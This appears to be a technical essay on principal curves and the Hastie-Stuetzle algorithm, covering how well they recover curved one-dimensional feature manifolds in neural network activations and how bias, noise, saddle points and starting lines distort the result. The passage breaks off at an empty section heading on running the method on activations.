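# Principal curves and one-dimensional feature manifolds in neural network activations: what they recover, and how bias and noise distort it

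## Curved features and what it means to recover one

A principal curve is a smooth curve through the middle of a cloud of data points. Each point on the curve is the average of the data points that are closer to it than to any other point on the curve. *Principal Curves and Surfaces*, Hastie's 1984 doctoral thesis at Stanford, proposed these curves as a curved counterpart to the first principal component, the straight line with the smallest average squared distance to the data. The method may have a new use in the study of neural networks, where researchers keep finding activations that lie near a curve, with position along the curve tracking a concept such as the year.

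A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token, called the activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized model whose weights anyone can download, an activation has 3,584 entries, so we can treat it as a point in 3,584-dimensional space. Collecting the activations at one layer from many texts gives a cloud of points. Researchers have long looked for structure in such clouds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the early examples a 1991 study in which Elman used principal components to trace the path of a small network's internal state through a sentence.

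Much of the current work assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) set out to question a version in which a network represents every concept along a single direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the few directions whose concepts are present. For example, the activation for the word "Paris" might be a sum of directions for France, capital cities and art, with nothing for baseball (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026, *How to Track Your Tangent Space*). Superposition is the representation of many concepts at once as a sum of vectors in one activation. Researchers generally suspect that networks hold far more concepts than an activation has dimensions, in which case the directions can be nearly perpendicular, but not all exactly perpendicular.

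Two tools recur in this literature, probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a model, in the simplest case a linear regression, trained to predict a concept's value from activations. It needs labels, which are the correct values for the training inputs. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the mean. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained without labels to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

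### One degree of freedom, several dimensions

A year or the number of characters in a line of text is a single number, and a weekday is a position in a cycle. The values of such concepts often don't lie along a straight line in activation space, as they would if each concept had one direction. Engels and colleagues found weekdays and months in order around circles in two language models. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku follow a twisting curve that takes six dimensions to describe well. A feature manifold is the set of points in activation space that a network uses for the values of one concept. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, explains that a concept whose values form an interval gives a curve and one whose values form a circle gives a loop, and that either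 may bend through more dimensions than the concept seems to need.

Whether this contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the usual wording combines two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, meaning that they add to one another and a more intense feature is a longer vector. Olah thinks the second claim is much deeper, and a curved feature violates only the first. Engels and colleagues accept this reading of their circles, each of which lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

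Curved features are also compatible with reading values off by linear projection. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, show this with an arc. Take a concept value z between 0 and 1, two perpendicular directions v₀ and v₁ of length 1, and a constant c, here 0.8. Represent z by the point

φ(z) = √(1 − c²z²) · v₀ + cz · v₁.

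Each point φ(z) has length 1, so the points lie on an arc of the unit circle, from (1, 0) at z = 0 to (0.6, 0.8) at z = 1. Projecting φ(z) onto v₁ gives 0.8z, and dividing by 0.8 returns z exactly. A linear probe would therefore score a perfect R² on these points even though they don't lie on a straight line, because the bend is all in the v₀ coordinate, which has zero weight in the probe.

A curved feature allows linear readouts that a straight one does not. On a straight line, every linear readout has the form a + bz, which only rises or only falls, so it cannot be high for the 1980s and low for both the 1950s and the 2010s. If a curve's coordinates are proportional to 1, z, z² and so on up to zᵖ, linear readouts can produce any polynomial in z up to degree p. Modell found something like this in the language model Llama 2-7b, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between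 1950 and 2020. Linear readouts best predicted a function close to the release date itself, but other functions of the date were also linearly readable, and together they roughly separated the decades. Gurnee and colleagues make a related argument about capacity. They argue that one dimension is too few to keep many counts apart despite noise, and a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful, so a curve that ripples through a handful of dimensions is a good compromise.

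A successful linear probe is weak evidence about a feature's shape. Gurnee and colleagues' linear probe for character count reached an R² of 0.985, even though the activations do not lie along a line. Activations that a linear probe can read may not form a simple curve either. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained linear probes for the order of magnitude of numbers in text and got R² values between 0.54 and 0.69 on held-out data from three models. Yet the mean activations for successive magnitudes took four or five dimensions to describe and showed no clear progression.

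A network may also use only part of a curve for a given task. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Qwen2.5-7B compares two numbers mainly along a single direction for each, even though its activations for numbers lie on a bent curve. Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026), in *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, then built a minimal model that outputs the largest number so far in a sequence of numbers from 1 to 1,000. Its learned vectors form a curve stretched along one axis, which accounts for 70% of the variance. When they replaced only the component along that axis with that of a larger number, the model kept the altered number after a later one should have replaced it at 40% of the relevant positions, but it almost never output the larger number. When they replaced everything except that component,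 the model output the larger number at 92% of positions and rarely changed how long it kept the altered number. A linear probe for the number's value scored 0.981 but pointed in a rather different direction from the axis used for comparison, with a cosine similarity of 0.216. The toy model shows that a number's order can be encoded separately from the rest of the curve's shape, though nobody knows how common this is in large models.

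### Measuring length and bend

A curve in activation space assigns a point f(λ) to each value of a single number λ. As λ increases, the point moves with velocity f′(λ), a vector tangent to the curve. Arc length is the distance the point travels, which is the integral of its speed ‖f′(λ)‖ over the corresponding range of λ. For a smooth curve, one can choose λ so that the speed is 1 everywhere, and then λ measures arc length.

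At unit speed, the acceleration f″(λ) comes entirely from turning. Its size is the curvature, and the radius of curvature is one divided by the curvature. Hastie describes this radius as that of the circle that touches the curve at the chosen point with the same tangent and acceleration.

A circle of radius r, traced at unit speed, is f(λ) = (r cos(λ/r), r sin(λ/r)). Differentiating twice gives an acceleration of size 1/r at every point, so the radius of curvature is r everywhere. A full circuit has arc length 2πr. Two opposite points are 2r apart in a straight line and πr apart along the curve, which is about 57% longer. A straight line has zero curvature and an infinite radius. On most curves the radius varies from place to place, and tight bends are the first parts to become hard to recover. A bend stays visible when the noise is small compared with the radius of curvature, but Hastie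 warns that when the noise is large, one cannot hope to recover much more than a nearly straight line.

### Five senses of "recovered"

Someone who reports having recovered a curve from activations may mean any of five things, and they can come apart.

The most basic claim is that a curve exists at all. One can draw a smooth curve through any handful of points, so a good-looking fit proves little. The activations might instead form separate clumps with nothing meaningful between them, as Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) conclude about weekdays in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Researchers often work with centroids, the mean activations over all inputs that share one value of a concept, but Bassi and Tomar point out that centroids can fall close to a line while the individual activations scatter widely or split into several groups.

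Recovering the order of points along a curve is a weaker result than recovering its shape, but it is easier to check where labels exist. The points only have to come in the right sequence, however much the curve stretches or bends. Modell and colleagues tested this on activations for the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbors, ranked the activations by their distance along these links from the mean activation for 1900, and compared the ranking with the calendar. The rank correlations were 0.97 by Kendall's measure and above 0.99 by Spearman's, both close to the maximum of 1.

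Recovering a curve's shape means recovering where it bends, how tightly, and in which dimensions. Two-dimensional plots are a poor guide because they can hide bends in other dimensions. Modell and colleagues found that weekday and month activations that look like circles in two dimensions also weave up and down through a third. Olah had raised the same worry in the Anthropic note, where he suggested that components small enough to pass for noise may be essential to the true geometry. A method that smooths away small wiggles could therefore preserve the order along the curve perfectly and still lose part of what the network uses.

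Length and distance are a further matter, because they concern how much of the curve each stretch of the concept takes up. In the arc above, the values of z from 0 to 0.5 cover an arc length of 0.41 and the values from 0.5 to 1 cover 0.52. The order is right but equal steps in the concept are unequal steps along the curve. Modell and colleagues give a condition under which this distortion disappears. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity s lie √(2 − 2s) apart. Suppose that for nearby concept values the similarity depends only on the squared distance d² between those values, through a smooth function g with g(0) = 1 and a negative slope g′(0). For small d the two points then lie about √(−2g′(0)) · d apart, with the same constant all along the curve. Adding up many small steps gives

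length along the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length in the concept.

If the condition holds for years, the 1910s and the 1980s take up equal lengths of the curve. A fitting method that cuts across tight bends would shorten some decades more than others, so distances along the fitted curve would be misleading about which years the network represents as close together.

A curve can be open, with two ends, or closed into a loop. Modell and colleagues note that if the match between concept values and points is continuous and one-to-one, and the concept's range is closed and bounded, the curve must have the same topology as the concept. Dates of the year should therefore form a loop, and the years of a century should form an open curve. In practice the two are easy to confuse. Engels and colleagues described the years in GPT-2 small as circular, based on a two-dimensional plot, but Modell and colleagues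 looked at the same kind of activations in three dimensions and saw an open curve, like a timeline. Some methods fix the topology in advance. For example, Hastie's definition of a principal curve excludes closed loops, and he notes that a circle requires a technical modification.

### Curves without labels

Researchers found most of the known curves because they already knew which variable to look for. Gurnee and colleagues could average the activations for each character count because a character count is easy to compute. They say the approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes hard to carry out for concepts with no obvious scale. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example of what this approach could miss. An unsupervised search, which uses no labels, found a curve that orders words by how well they rhyme with "-ore",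 from "door" through "car" to "wire". Researchers would be unlikely to collect labels for that in advance. A sparse autoencoder had split the same curve into about two dozen features, and the rhyme isn't apparent from their descriptions, such as words beginning with "Hor".

Principal curves look well suited to this situation. Hastie observed that ordinary regression must treat one variable as the response, whereas a principal curve treats all variables alike. Applied to activations, the method would return a curve and each input's position on it. A researcher could then look at what the inputs at each end have in common. This would extend an established practice that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes, in which researchers run unlabeled inputs through a model, collect the activations and apply principal component analysis or a similar technique, in the hope that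 structure in the activations matches structure in the computation. The paper adds that such techniques no longer dominate work on language models.

The faults of principal curves have been known since the method was introduced. Hastie's thesis calls the procedures "inherently biased" and says that even under ideal conditions, the principal curve of noisy data generally differs from the generating curve, the true curve to which the noise was added. *Another look at principal curves and surfaces* adds that a principal curve is not guaranteed to exist for every distribution, and describes attempts in the 1990s to reduce the bias or change the definition. Hastie demonstrated the method on a circle in the plane and a helix in three dimensions, but activations have thousands of dimensions, and the concept of interest is only one of many that contribute to each activation. The question is which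 of the five properties (existence, order, shape, length, and whether the curve is open or closed) a principal curve can still get right under those conditions.

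## What a principal curve is

Hastie defined principal curves for probability distributions first and then adapted the definition to data sets. Let X be a random point from the distribution, for example the activation at one layer for a randomly chosen token. Let f be a smooth curve, with f(λ) the point at position λ along it. For any point x, the projection index λ_f(x) is the position of the point on the curve closest to x:

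λ_f(x) = the largest λ for which ‖x − f(λ)‖ is as small as possible.

Here ‖x − f(λ)‖ is the straight-line distance from x to f(λ). "Largest" matters only when several points on the curve tie for closest to x. For example, the center of a circular arc is equally far from every point on the arc, so it is assigned to the end with the highest λ.

A curve is self-consistent if, for every λ,

f(λ) = E[X | λ_f(X) = λ].

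The right-hand side is the average of X over all draws whose projection index is λ. A principal curve is a smooth, self-consistent curve that does not cross itself or close into a loop.

If points are spread evenly over a rectangle 10 units wide and 2 units high, the horizontal midline is a principal curve, because the points that project to any spot on it form a vertical segment centered on that spot. A horizontal line slightly higher up is not a principal curve, because the average of each segment is still on the midline. In more dimensions, the segment becomes a slice perpendicular to the curve. For activations in Qwen2.5-7B, the slice would have 3,583 dimensions, and the average of the points in it has to match the spot on the curve in all of them.

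### The connection to squared distance

Hastie's main theorem connects principal curves to the quantity that the first principal component minimizes among straight lines, the average squared distance to the data:

D²(f) = E‖X − f(λ_f(X))‖².

The curve f is a critical point of D² if, for every smooth curve g, replacing f(λ) with f(λ) + εg(λ) gives a D² whose derivative with respect to ε is zero at ε = 0. It can be proved that a curve defined on a closed interval is a principal curve if and only if it is a critical point of D².

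The core of the proof is short. Suppose that each data point stays attached to the position it projected to before the nudge. Write m(λ) for the average of the points at position λ. Differentiating the squared distance gives

dD²/dε = −2 E[(m(λ) − f(λ)) · g(λ)],

where the dot is the inner product and the outer average runs over the positions of the data. If the curve is self-consistent, m and f are equal, and the derivative is zero whatever g is. If m differs from f along some stretch, we can choose a g that points from f towards m on that stretch. The derivative is then negative, so f was not a critical point.

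The points do not actually stay attached, because moving the curve changes which part of it is closest. Hastie therefore bounds the change in distance from above and below, using the old positions for one bound and the new positions for the other. The bounds converge as long as the positions shift continuously. Continuity can fail only at ambiguity points, which have more than one closest point on the curve, and Hastie proves that these have probability zero. Points beyond an end of the curve would all project to the endpoint and pull the average outwards, so the theorem may require cutting off the tails of the distribution.

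It follows that a straight principal curve is a principal component, though not necessarily the first. Such a line is critical under every nudge, including those that only tilt it. Hastie shows that a line through the mean is critical under tilts exactly when its direction is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix. A principal component need not be a principal curve, however, as an example in Tarpey and Flury's *Self-Consistency* (1996) shows. Suppose points are spread evenly over the upper half of a disk of radius 1. The first principal component is horizontal, but the points at horizontal position x have average height ½√(1 − x²), which is 0.5 in the middle and 0 at the edges. These averages form an arch, so the horizontal line is not self-consistent. The second component, which is vertical, is self-consistent because the half-disk is symmetric about it.

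Self-consistency also splits the variance in two, as it does for principal components:

total variance of X = D²(f) + variance of f(λ_f(X)),

with variances summed over coordinates. The last term is the variance that the curve explains. In Hastie's data on two lipoprotein concentrations in the blood of 81 sedentary men, a principal curve explained 92.6% of the variance and the principal component line 89%. For curves fitted to data the identity holds only approximately, because practical smoothing methods do not compute exact conditional averages.

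### Existence

Kégl, Krzyzak and colleagues wrote in *Learning and Design of Principal Curves* (2000) that principal curves had been proved to exist only in special cases, such as radially symmetric densities and the uniform density on a rectangle or a ring, and that their existence in general was an open problem. *Monotone Curve Estimation via Convex Duality* (2025) still lists the lack of a general existence proof among the limitations of Hastie's approach.

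The known examples in the plane come largely from Duchamp and Stuetzle, who turned self-consistency into a differential equation. Beinert, Bërdëllima and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dynamical System of Principal Curves in R^d*, extended the equation to higher dimensions. The planar version shows what self-consistency asks of a curve. At a point where the curve has curvature κ, let u be the distance from the curve along the perpendicular, positive towards the inside of the bend. The points that project to a short stretch of curve fill a wedge that narrows on the inside and widens on the outside, in proportion to 1 − κu. Their average lies on the curve only if

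κ = ∫ u p(u) du / ∫ u² p(u) du,

where p(u) is the density of the data along the perpendicular, and the integrals leave out any points that are closer to another part of the curve. So the curve has to bend towards the side where the numerator finds more mass, by just enough that the widening of the wedge on the other side restores the balance.

Beinert and colleagues give the example of a quarter disk of radius 1 with points spread evenly over it. A quarter circle of radius 2/3 centered at the corner is a principal curve. Each perpendicular runs from the corner, where u = 2/3, to the rim, where u = −1/3. With constant density, the integrals of u and u² are 1/6 and 1/9, and their ratio is 3/2, the curvature of a circle of radius 2/3.

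### Many curves for one cloud

A distribution that has a principal curve often has several. Hastie notes that for a spherically symmetric distribution, every line through the mean is a principal curve. According to *Principal Curves and Related Areas*, a thesis chapter reviewing the early literature, Duchamp and Stuetzle found that uniform rectangles and rings have oscillating principal curves as well as the obvious straight and circular ones. They also showed that if a density in the plane has several principal curves, they must cross.

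Hastie considered a stricter class, in which the projection index must be continuous, so that data points close to each other project to nearby positions. Each data point then has only one closest point on the curve, the curve cannot fold back near itself, and no data can lie at or beyond a center of curvature. If the noise is unbounded, as Gaussian noise is, only straight lines meet these conditions.

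For a uniform disk, Hastie argues informally that the only principal curves in this class are straight lines through the center. The curve cannot end inside the disk, because points beyond the end would unbalance the average there. It also cannot circle around inside, because some data would then lie at a center of curvature. So it enters once and leaves once, and by symmetry it enters at a right angle to the rim, along a diameter. If it then started to bend left, the perpendicular would become longer on the right, and the wedge of points would also be wider on the right, which is the outside of the bend. Both effects would move the average to the right of the curve, so the curve would not be self-consistent. Hastie also conjectures that the only principal curves of ellipsoidal distributions are their principal components.

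Without the continuity condition, a disk of radius 1 also admits the circle of radius 2/3 around its center. The points that project to any spot on this circle lie along one radius of the disk, and, as in the quarter disk, their average is 2/3 of the way out. The circle is therefore self-consistent, though as a closed loop it needs the technical modification that Hastie mentions. The projection index jumps only at the center, which is the same distance from every point on the circle.

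This circle explains most of the disk's variance, even though the disk is evenly filled and has no ring in it. The total variance of the disk is 1/2. The circle explains (2/3)² = 4/9, or 89% of it, while a diameter explains 1/4, or 50%.

The same thing happens in higher dimensions. In a spherically symmetric cloud, every plane through the center contains a self-consistent circle, whose radius is the average length of the data points' projections onto that plane. For Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of p dimensions, the circle explains π/2, or about 1.57, of a total variance of p, compared with 1 for a line. With thousands of dimensions, this share is tiny. A tiny share is a reason to be suspicious of a curve but not proof that it is spurious, because a real feature may also account for only a small share of the variance in activations.

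### Saddle points

A critical point of the average squared distance can be a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point, from which the distance falls in some directions and rises in others. Among straight lines through the mean, the first principal component minimizes this distance and the last maximizes it. Duchamp and Stuetzle (1996), in *Extremal properties of principal curves in the plane*, proved that all principal curves in the plane are saddle points, so none of them is a minimum or a maximum.

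We can see why in a simple case. Suppose the data spread evenly along a very long straight line, with variance σ² in some perpendicular direction. Replace the line with a ripple in that direction, with small height a and wavelength w. Expanding the distance to second order in a shows that the average squared distance changes by about

(a²/2) · (1 − (2πσ/w)²).

The 1 is the error added by moving the curve away from the middle of the data. The negative term is the error removed by reprojection, since a point off to one side can now project to a nearer part of the ripple. Ripples longer than 2πσ make the fit worse and shorter ones make it better, so the straight line is a saddle point. This happens even if the data itself has no ripples, as long as it has some width.

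If the improvement continues far enough, the curve winds through the entire cloud. Gerber (2021), in *Saddlepoints in Unsupervised Least Squares*, found the same problem in autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input. If the encoder compresses each input to one number, the decoder traces out a curve. Gerber showed that the critical points of the squared error are principal curves in a slightly weaker sense. The line from each data point to its assigned point on the curve must be perpendicular to the curve, but the assigned point need not be the closest. All of these critical points are saddle points except those with zero error, which are space-filling curves or, if the encoder may output as many numbers as it receives, networks that copy their input.

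An algorithm that keeps reducing the distance will therefore move away from a principal curve unless something else holds it there. Duchamp and Stuetzle say the saddle points are why cross-validation fails to choose a curve's complexity. Warren, Afanassiev and colleagues (2025), in *Principal Curves in Metric Spaces and the Space of Probability Measures*, cite a further result that the critical points are unstable under small changes in the distribution, so two samples of activations from the same model might have rather different principal curves.

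One solution is to minimize something other than distance. Gerber describes an earlier objective, developed with Whitaker, that applies a penalty when the line from a data point to its assigned position on the curve is not perpendicular to the curve. Principal curves are minima of that objective.

### Limiting the length

Kégl and colleagues kept the squared distance but limited the curve's length. They define a principal curve of length L as a continuous curve that minimizes the expected squared distance to the data among all curves no longer than L. Without the limit, a long enough smooth curve could make this distance arbitrarily small for any distribution with a density. They prove that a minimizer exists for every L if the distribution has finite variance. It may have corners or cross itself, and several curves may achieve the same minimum.

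The new definition also comes with a guarantee about learning from data. It applies to the chain of k straight segments, with total length at most L, that best fits n independent data points from a bounded region. If k grows in proportion to n^(1/3), the chain's expected squared distance exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times n^(−1/3). Halving this bound takes about eight times as much data. The exponent does not depend on the number of dimensions, but the constant does, which makes the guarantee less encouraging for activations. The guarantee also covers only the distance, and a curve could achieve nearly the optimal distance while following a different path from the optimal curve. Finding the best chain is computationally hard, so the practical algorithm from Kégl and colleagues only approximates it. They acknowledge that the theory gives little guidance on choosing L.

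Later work showed that the length limit has a price. Delattre and Fischer (2018), in *On principal curves with a length constraint*, proved that an optimal curve uses its full length, unless a curve of that length can pass through all the data. They also derived an equation for its shape. For a smooth stretch it has the form

(average of X − f(t) over points that project to t) × (density of data at t) = −c f″(t),

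where c is a positive constant and f″ points towards the inside of the bend. Where the curve is straight, the right-hand side is zero and the curve is self-consistent. Where it bends, the average of the data lies outside the curve, so the curve cuts the corner. Delattre and Fischer also showed that a positive share of the data projects onto each endpoint of an open curve, which means that the curve stops short of the data at both ends. In the plane, at least, an optimal curve never crosses itself. *Estimation via length-constrained generalized empirical principal curves under small noise* (2019) extends the existence result to other measures of distance.

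Warren and colleagues use a penalty instead of a hard limit. They minimize

average squared distance + β × length,

where β sets the price of length. A small calculation shows the corner-cutting. Suppose the data lie exactly on a circle of radius 1, with no noise, and we fit a closed circle of radius r with the same center. The objective is (1 − r)² + 2πβr, and the best radius is 1 − πβ. With β = 0.05 that is 0.84, so the fitted loop is 16% too short even though the data are perfect.

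Warren and colleagues prove that minimizers exist for any β above zero, but they are not always unique. For points spread evenly over an equilateral triangle, rotating or reflecting one minimizer can give another. As the sample grows, however, the fitted curves approach the set of minimizers for the full distribution. If the data lie exactly on a curve that does not cross itself, letting the number of points go to infinity and then β go to zero recovers the curve and the order of the points along it, up to reversal. This is the strongest recovery result here, but it assumes the data have no width around the curve. If the distribution has width, a very small β again favors curves that wind through the cloud.

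### What self-consistency is evidence for

Tarpey and Flury generalized self-consistency from curves to any summary of a distribution. A random vector Y is self-consistent for X if E[X | Y] = Y. Two useless summaries satisfy this condition: the overall mean, which discards everything except location, and X itself, which summarizes nothing.

A self-consistent curve is centered in the data, meaning that the points that project to each position on the curve average to that position. The data may still lie far from the curve, and they need not have been generated by adding noise to a curve, as the circle in the filled disk shows. Even when the data do come from a curve plus noise, that curve may not be self-consistent, because noise around a curved line generally shifts the averages off it. Self-consistency alone therefore doesn't establish that a feature manifold exists or what shape it has.

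Failing the test can be more informative. Tarpey and Flury examined the logarithms of shell length and width for 24 female turtles. If the first principal component were self-consistent, the second component should average about zero everywhere along it. Instead, its values were all positive at both ends and mostly negative in the middle, which is evidence against a straight line through the middle of the data. The same check is easy to run on activations, though Tarpey and Flury knew of no formal statistical test for it. Even a clear failure wouldn't show what should replace the line, because the first principal component of the half-disk fails in the same way, and the half-disk is a filled region with no curve in it.

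## The Hastie-Stuetzle algorithm

Self-consistency suggests a way to find a principal curve. Take any curve, average the data that project to each position, and check whether the averages lie on the curve. If they don't, they trace out a new curve, which can go through the same check. Hastie turned this into an algorithm, which now also carries the name of Werner Stuetzle, co-author of the 1989 journal article on it. For data points x₁, …, xₙ, it runs as follows:

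```
f   ← first principal component line
λ_i ← position on f closest to x_i, for every i
repeat
    for each coordinate j:
        f_j ← smooth of coordinate j of the data against λ
    λ_i ← position on the new f closest to x_i, for every i
    rescale the λ_i to arc length along f
    D²  ← average of ‖x_i − f(λ_i)‖²
until D² stops falling
```

The definition uses the average of all points at exactly the same position, but a finite data set usually has only one point at each position, so the smoothing step averages over points at nearby positions. The span is the fraction of the data included in each average. With 100 points and a span of 0.3, each average includes about 30 points. Rescaling to arc length puts positions in the same units as the data.

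### Why the distance falls

With unlimited data and exact averages, no step can raise the average squared distance D². First hold the positions fixed and move the curve. If m(λ) is the average of the points at position λ, then

E‖X − f(λ)‖² = E‖X − m(λ)‖² + E‖m(λ) − f(λ)‖²,

where λ is the position of X. Replacing f with m removes the last term. Then hold the new curve fixed and project again. Each point goes to its closest position, which cannot be further away than its old one. D² cannot go below zero, so it approaches a limit.

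The curve isn't guaranteed to converge. Hastie thought the algorithm might oscillate between curves at the same distance from the data, but never found an example. The formula above rules this out when the averages are exact, because any move to a different curve lowers the distance. But it doesn't rule out endless drift. The squared sizes of the moves must have a finite sum, and moves of size 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet that condition while adding up to an infinite length.

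*Principal Manifold Estimation with Riemannian Templates* (Meng and Perez, 2026) reports that the original algorithm still has no convergence proof, and proves convergence for a version that penalizes the curve's second derivative. The proof assumes that the starting curve lies in a region where the iteration can stop only at the best penalized curve. It also assumes that every data point has a single closest point on any curve that the iterations approach, which limits how noisy the data can be. Under these assumptions, the algorithm converges to the best penalized curve, which may differ from the curve that generated the data.

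A falling distance also doesn't guarantee that the curve is approaching a principal curve, because principal curves are saddle points of that distance. For the long straight cloud from the previous section, with variance σ² in a perpendicular direction, one exact iteration multiplies the height of a small ripple of wavelength w by (2πσ/w)² to first order. Ripples shorter than 2πσ therefore grow with every pass. In practice, the smoother suppresses them, because averaging over a stretch longer than the ripple mostly flattens it.

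### The circle example

Hastie's first demonstration used 100 points from a circle of radius 5, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in both coordinates. The root mean squared distance from the points to the starting line was 3.43. The distance fell with each of the next eight plotted iterations, reaching 1.60. The program then reduced the span, and the distance dropped to 0.97 and finally 0.96.

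The points' order along the starting line is almost entirely wrong. Points from the top and bottom of the circle share positions on the line, so they nearly cancel when averaged, and the first new curve is only slightly bent. This bend separates some of the points that had shared a position, so the next curve can bend further.

The slow start ultimately comes from the distribution behind these points, which looks the same in every direction from the center. Every line through the center is therefore already a principal curve, and with unlimited data the algorithm would stop at its starting line. It moved only because the sample of 100 points was irregular. Larger samples are less irregular, so for a feature that forms a circle in activation space, collecting more data could make it harder for the algorithm to leave that line.

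The final distance of 0.96 is a little below the 0.99 that Hastie calculates for the best circle with unlimited data. Hastie attributes this to overfitting, since the distance is measured on the same points used to fit the curve. If the fit uses q parameters, the squared distance needs a correction factor of about n/(n − q), and q = 6 would account for the difference.

The span has to start large, because Hastie found that with a small initial span the curve bends too fast and "may get lost". The most successful approach was to start with 50% of the data in each average, let the procedure converge, and then repeat with 40% and 30%. By then the curve had its general shape, and a data-driven rule could set the final span.

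### Dependence on the starting line

The algorithm's result can depend heavily on the line it starts from, as a parabola shows. Take points (t, t²) with t spread evenly between −T and T. The horizontal variance is T²/3 and the vertical variance is 4T⁴/45. If T is below about 1.94, the first principal component is horizontal, the points project onto it in the right order, and a single exact iteration returns the parabola. If T is larger, the first principal component is vertical. The points (−t, t²) and (t, t²) then project to the same position, and their average lies on the line, so the algorithm stops at the line.

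Kolenikov, in *Additional materials for “Principal curves” presentation*, ran the algorithm on noisy parabola data. When the algorithm started from the first principal component, the sum of squared distances was 6.0 after three iterations, 7.8 after seven, 4.4 after 24 and 5.0 after 30. When it started from the horizontal coordinate, on what appears to be the same sample, the sum reached 4.4 in three iterations. With a wider smoothing window, the sum was still 6.4 after 30 iterations from the principal component.

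The distance can rise when a smoother replaces exact averages. In one of Kolenikov's runs on a noisy circle, the sum rose from 8.7 at the fifth iteration to 11.0 at the seventh, then fell to 6.0 by the fifteenth. A program that stopped at the first increase would have returned a much worse curve.

Kolenikov's last example is closer to activations because each data point was a whole function recorded at about 40 places. A run from the first principal component ended with a sum of squared distances of 21.3, and one from a random start ended with 37.1, which is 74% more. Kolenikov calls the results quite similar, and the curves explain similar shares of the variance, about 98% and 96%. Explained variance makes the difference look small, so it is a poor way to check whether two runs agree. Comparing the order in which they place the points would be better.

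For activations, I would not rely on the first principal component alone.

The first principal component, the algorithm's usual starting line, may follow a different feature from the one being studied. Even when it follows the right one, projecting a curve that twists through several dimensions, like the one for character counts, onto a line may change the order of its points. Getting the same order from several different starts is better evidence that the order is right than the convergence of a single run.

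### Crossings, branches and loops

A principal curve by definition does not cross itself, but the algorithm can produce a curve that does, because it smooths each coordinate separately at every iteration. It then assigns each point near the crossing to the closer strand, which can give neighboring activations distant positions along the curve.

Branches are a problem for any method that returns a single curve. If the data form a Y, the curve can follow one arm and miss the other, run through the empty space between them, or go out along one arm and double back to the other. A concept whose values split into two families could produce any of these curves, and the order of the points along each would be misleading.

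Fitting a loop requires a closed starting curve and a smoother that treats the last positions as neighbors of the first. Meng and Perez make the curve closed by defining it on a circle instead of an interval. They suggest choosing between the two with topological data analysis, which estimates features such as the number of holes in a point cloud. Too strong a smoothness penalty flattens an open curve into the first principal component line but shrinks a loop to a point at the mean of the data. The user decides whether the curve is closed, so a closed fit is not evidence that the feature is a loop.

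### What the software does

*Fit a Principal Curve in Arbitrary Dimension* (Hastie, Weingessel and colleagues, 2021) documents the standard implementation, the R package princurve. By default, it starts from the first principal component, smooths with a spline, and stops when an iteration changes the total squared distance by no more than 0.1%, or after ten iterations. Hastie's circle run took at least ten, so this limit is tight for a difficult start. The package reports whether the fit converged and extends the ends of the curve so that points beyond them don't bunch up at the endpoints.

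The package has no default schedule of shrinking spans, but it accepts an earlier fit as the starting curve. A user can therefore reproduce Hastie's schedule by refitting with successively smaller spans.

For closed curves, the package offers a periodic smoother and applies a bias correction after each fit. By default, the starting curve is a circle in the first two coordinates, with zeros in all the others. In raw activations, the first two coordinates have no special meaning, and zero may be far from the data. It therefore helps to center the activations and rotate them so that the first two coordinates span the most promising plane, or to supply a different starting curve.

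### Monotone curves

The algorithm has to iterate because the curve and the positions depend on each other. *Monotone Curve Estimation via Convex Duality* avoids this by considering only monotone curves, along which no coordinate decreases. The sum of the coordinates then increases along the curve, so it can serve as the position, and it can be calculated for every data point without knowing the curve.

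In two dimensions, the method looks for convex functions f₁ and f₂ such that f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) is at least x₁x₂ everywhere. The points where the two sides are equal form a monotone set. For example, if both functions are x²/2, the gap f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) − x₁x₂ is (x₁ − x₂)²/2, which is zero on the line x₁ = x₂. The fit minimizes the average gap over the data plus a multiple of the squared distance from each point to its position on the curve.

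The first gain is existence. A solution exists for any distribution with finite variance, given suitable bounds on the functions. The second is a guarantee about the curve itself, where Kégl and colleagues had one only for its distance to the data. For bounded data in k dimensions, the mean squared error between the fitted and true curves is at most

C · (total noise variance) + C′ · k · n^(−1/3),

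where C and C′ are constants. The first term does not shrink with more data. It also adds up the noise over all dimensions, so for activations, where everything unrelated to the concept counts as noise, the bound could be too loose to be useful.

The drawback is that the method assumes the curve is monotone, at least after a rotation of the data. The tangents of a monotone curve have no negative coordinates, so no two of them are more than 90 degrees apart, and rotation preserves angles. The method therefore excludes any curve that breaks this limit, including loops, semicircles and deep parabolas. The short arc in the first section turns by only 53 degrees and would qualify, but a curve with pronounced ripples probably would not.

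In simulations with 5,000 points and monotone true curves, the method usually beat the Hastie-Stuetzle algorithm. On the hardest two-dimensional curve, its error was 0.030, compared with 0.087 for Hastie-Stuetzle, measured by how far the points of the fitted curve must move to match the true one. With a tenth of the noise variance, Hastie-Stuetzle did better, with an error of 0.003 compared with 0.009. The method uses convex functions, but it fits them with neural networks trained by gradient descent, so it may not find the best curve.

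### Setting up a run on activations

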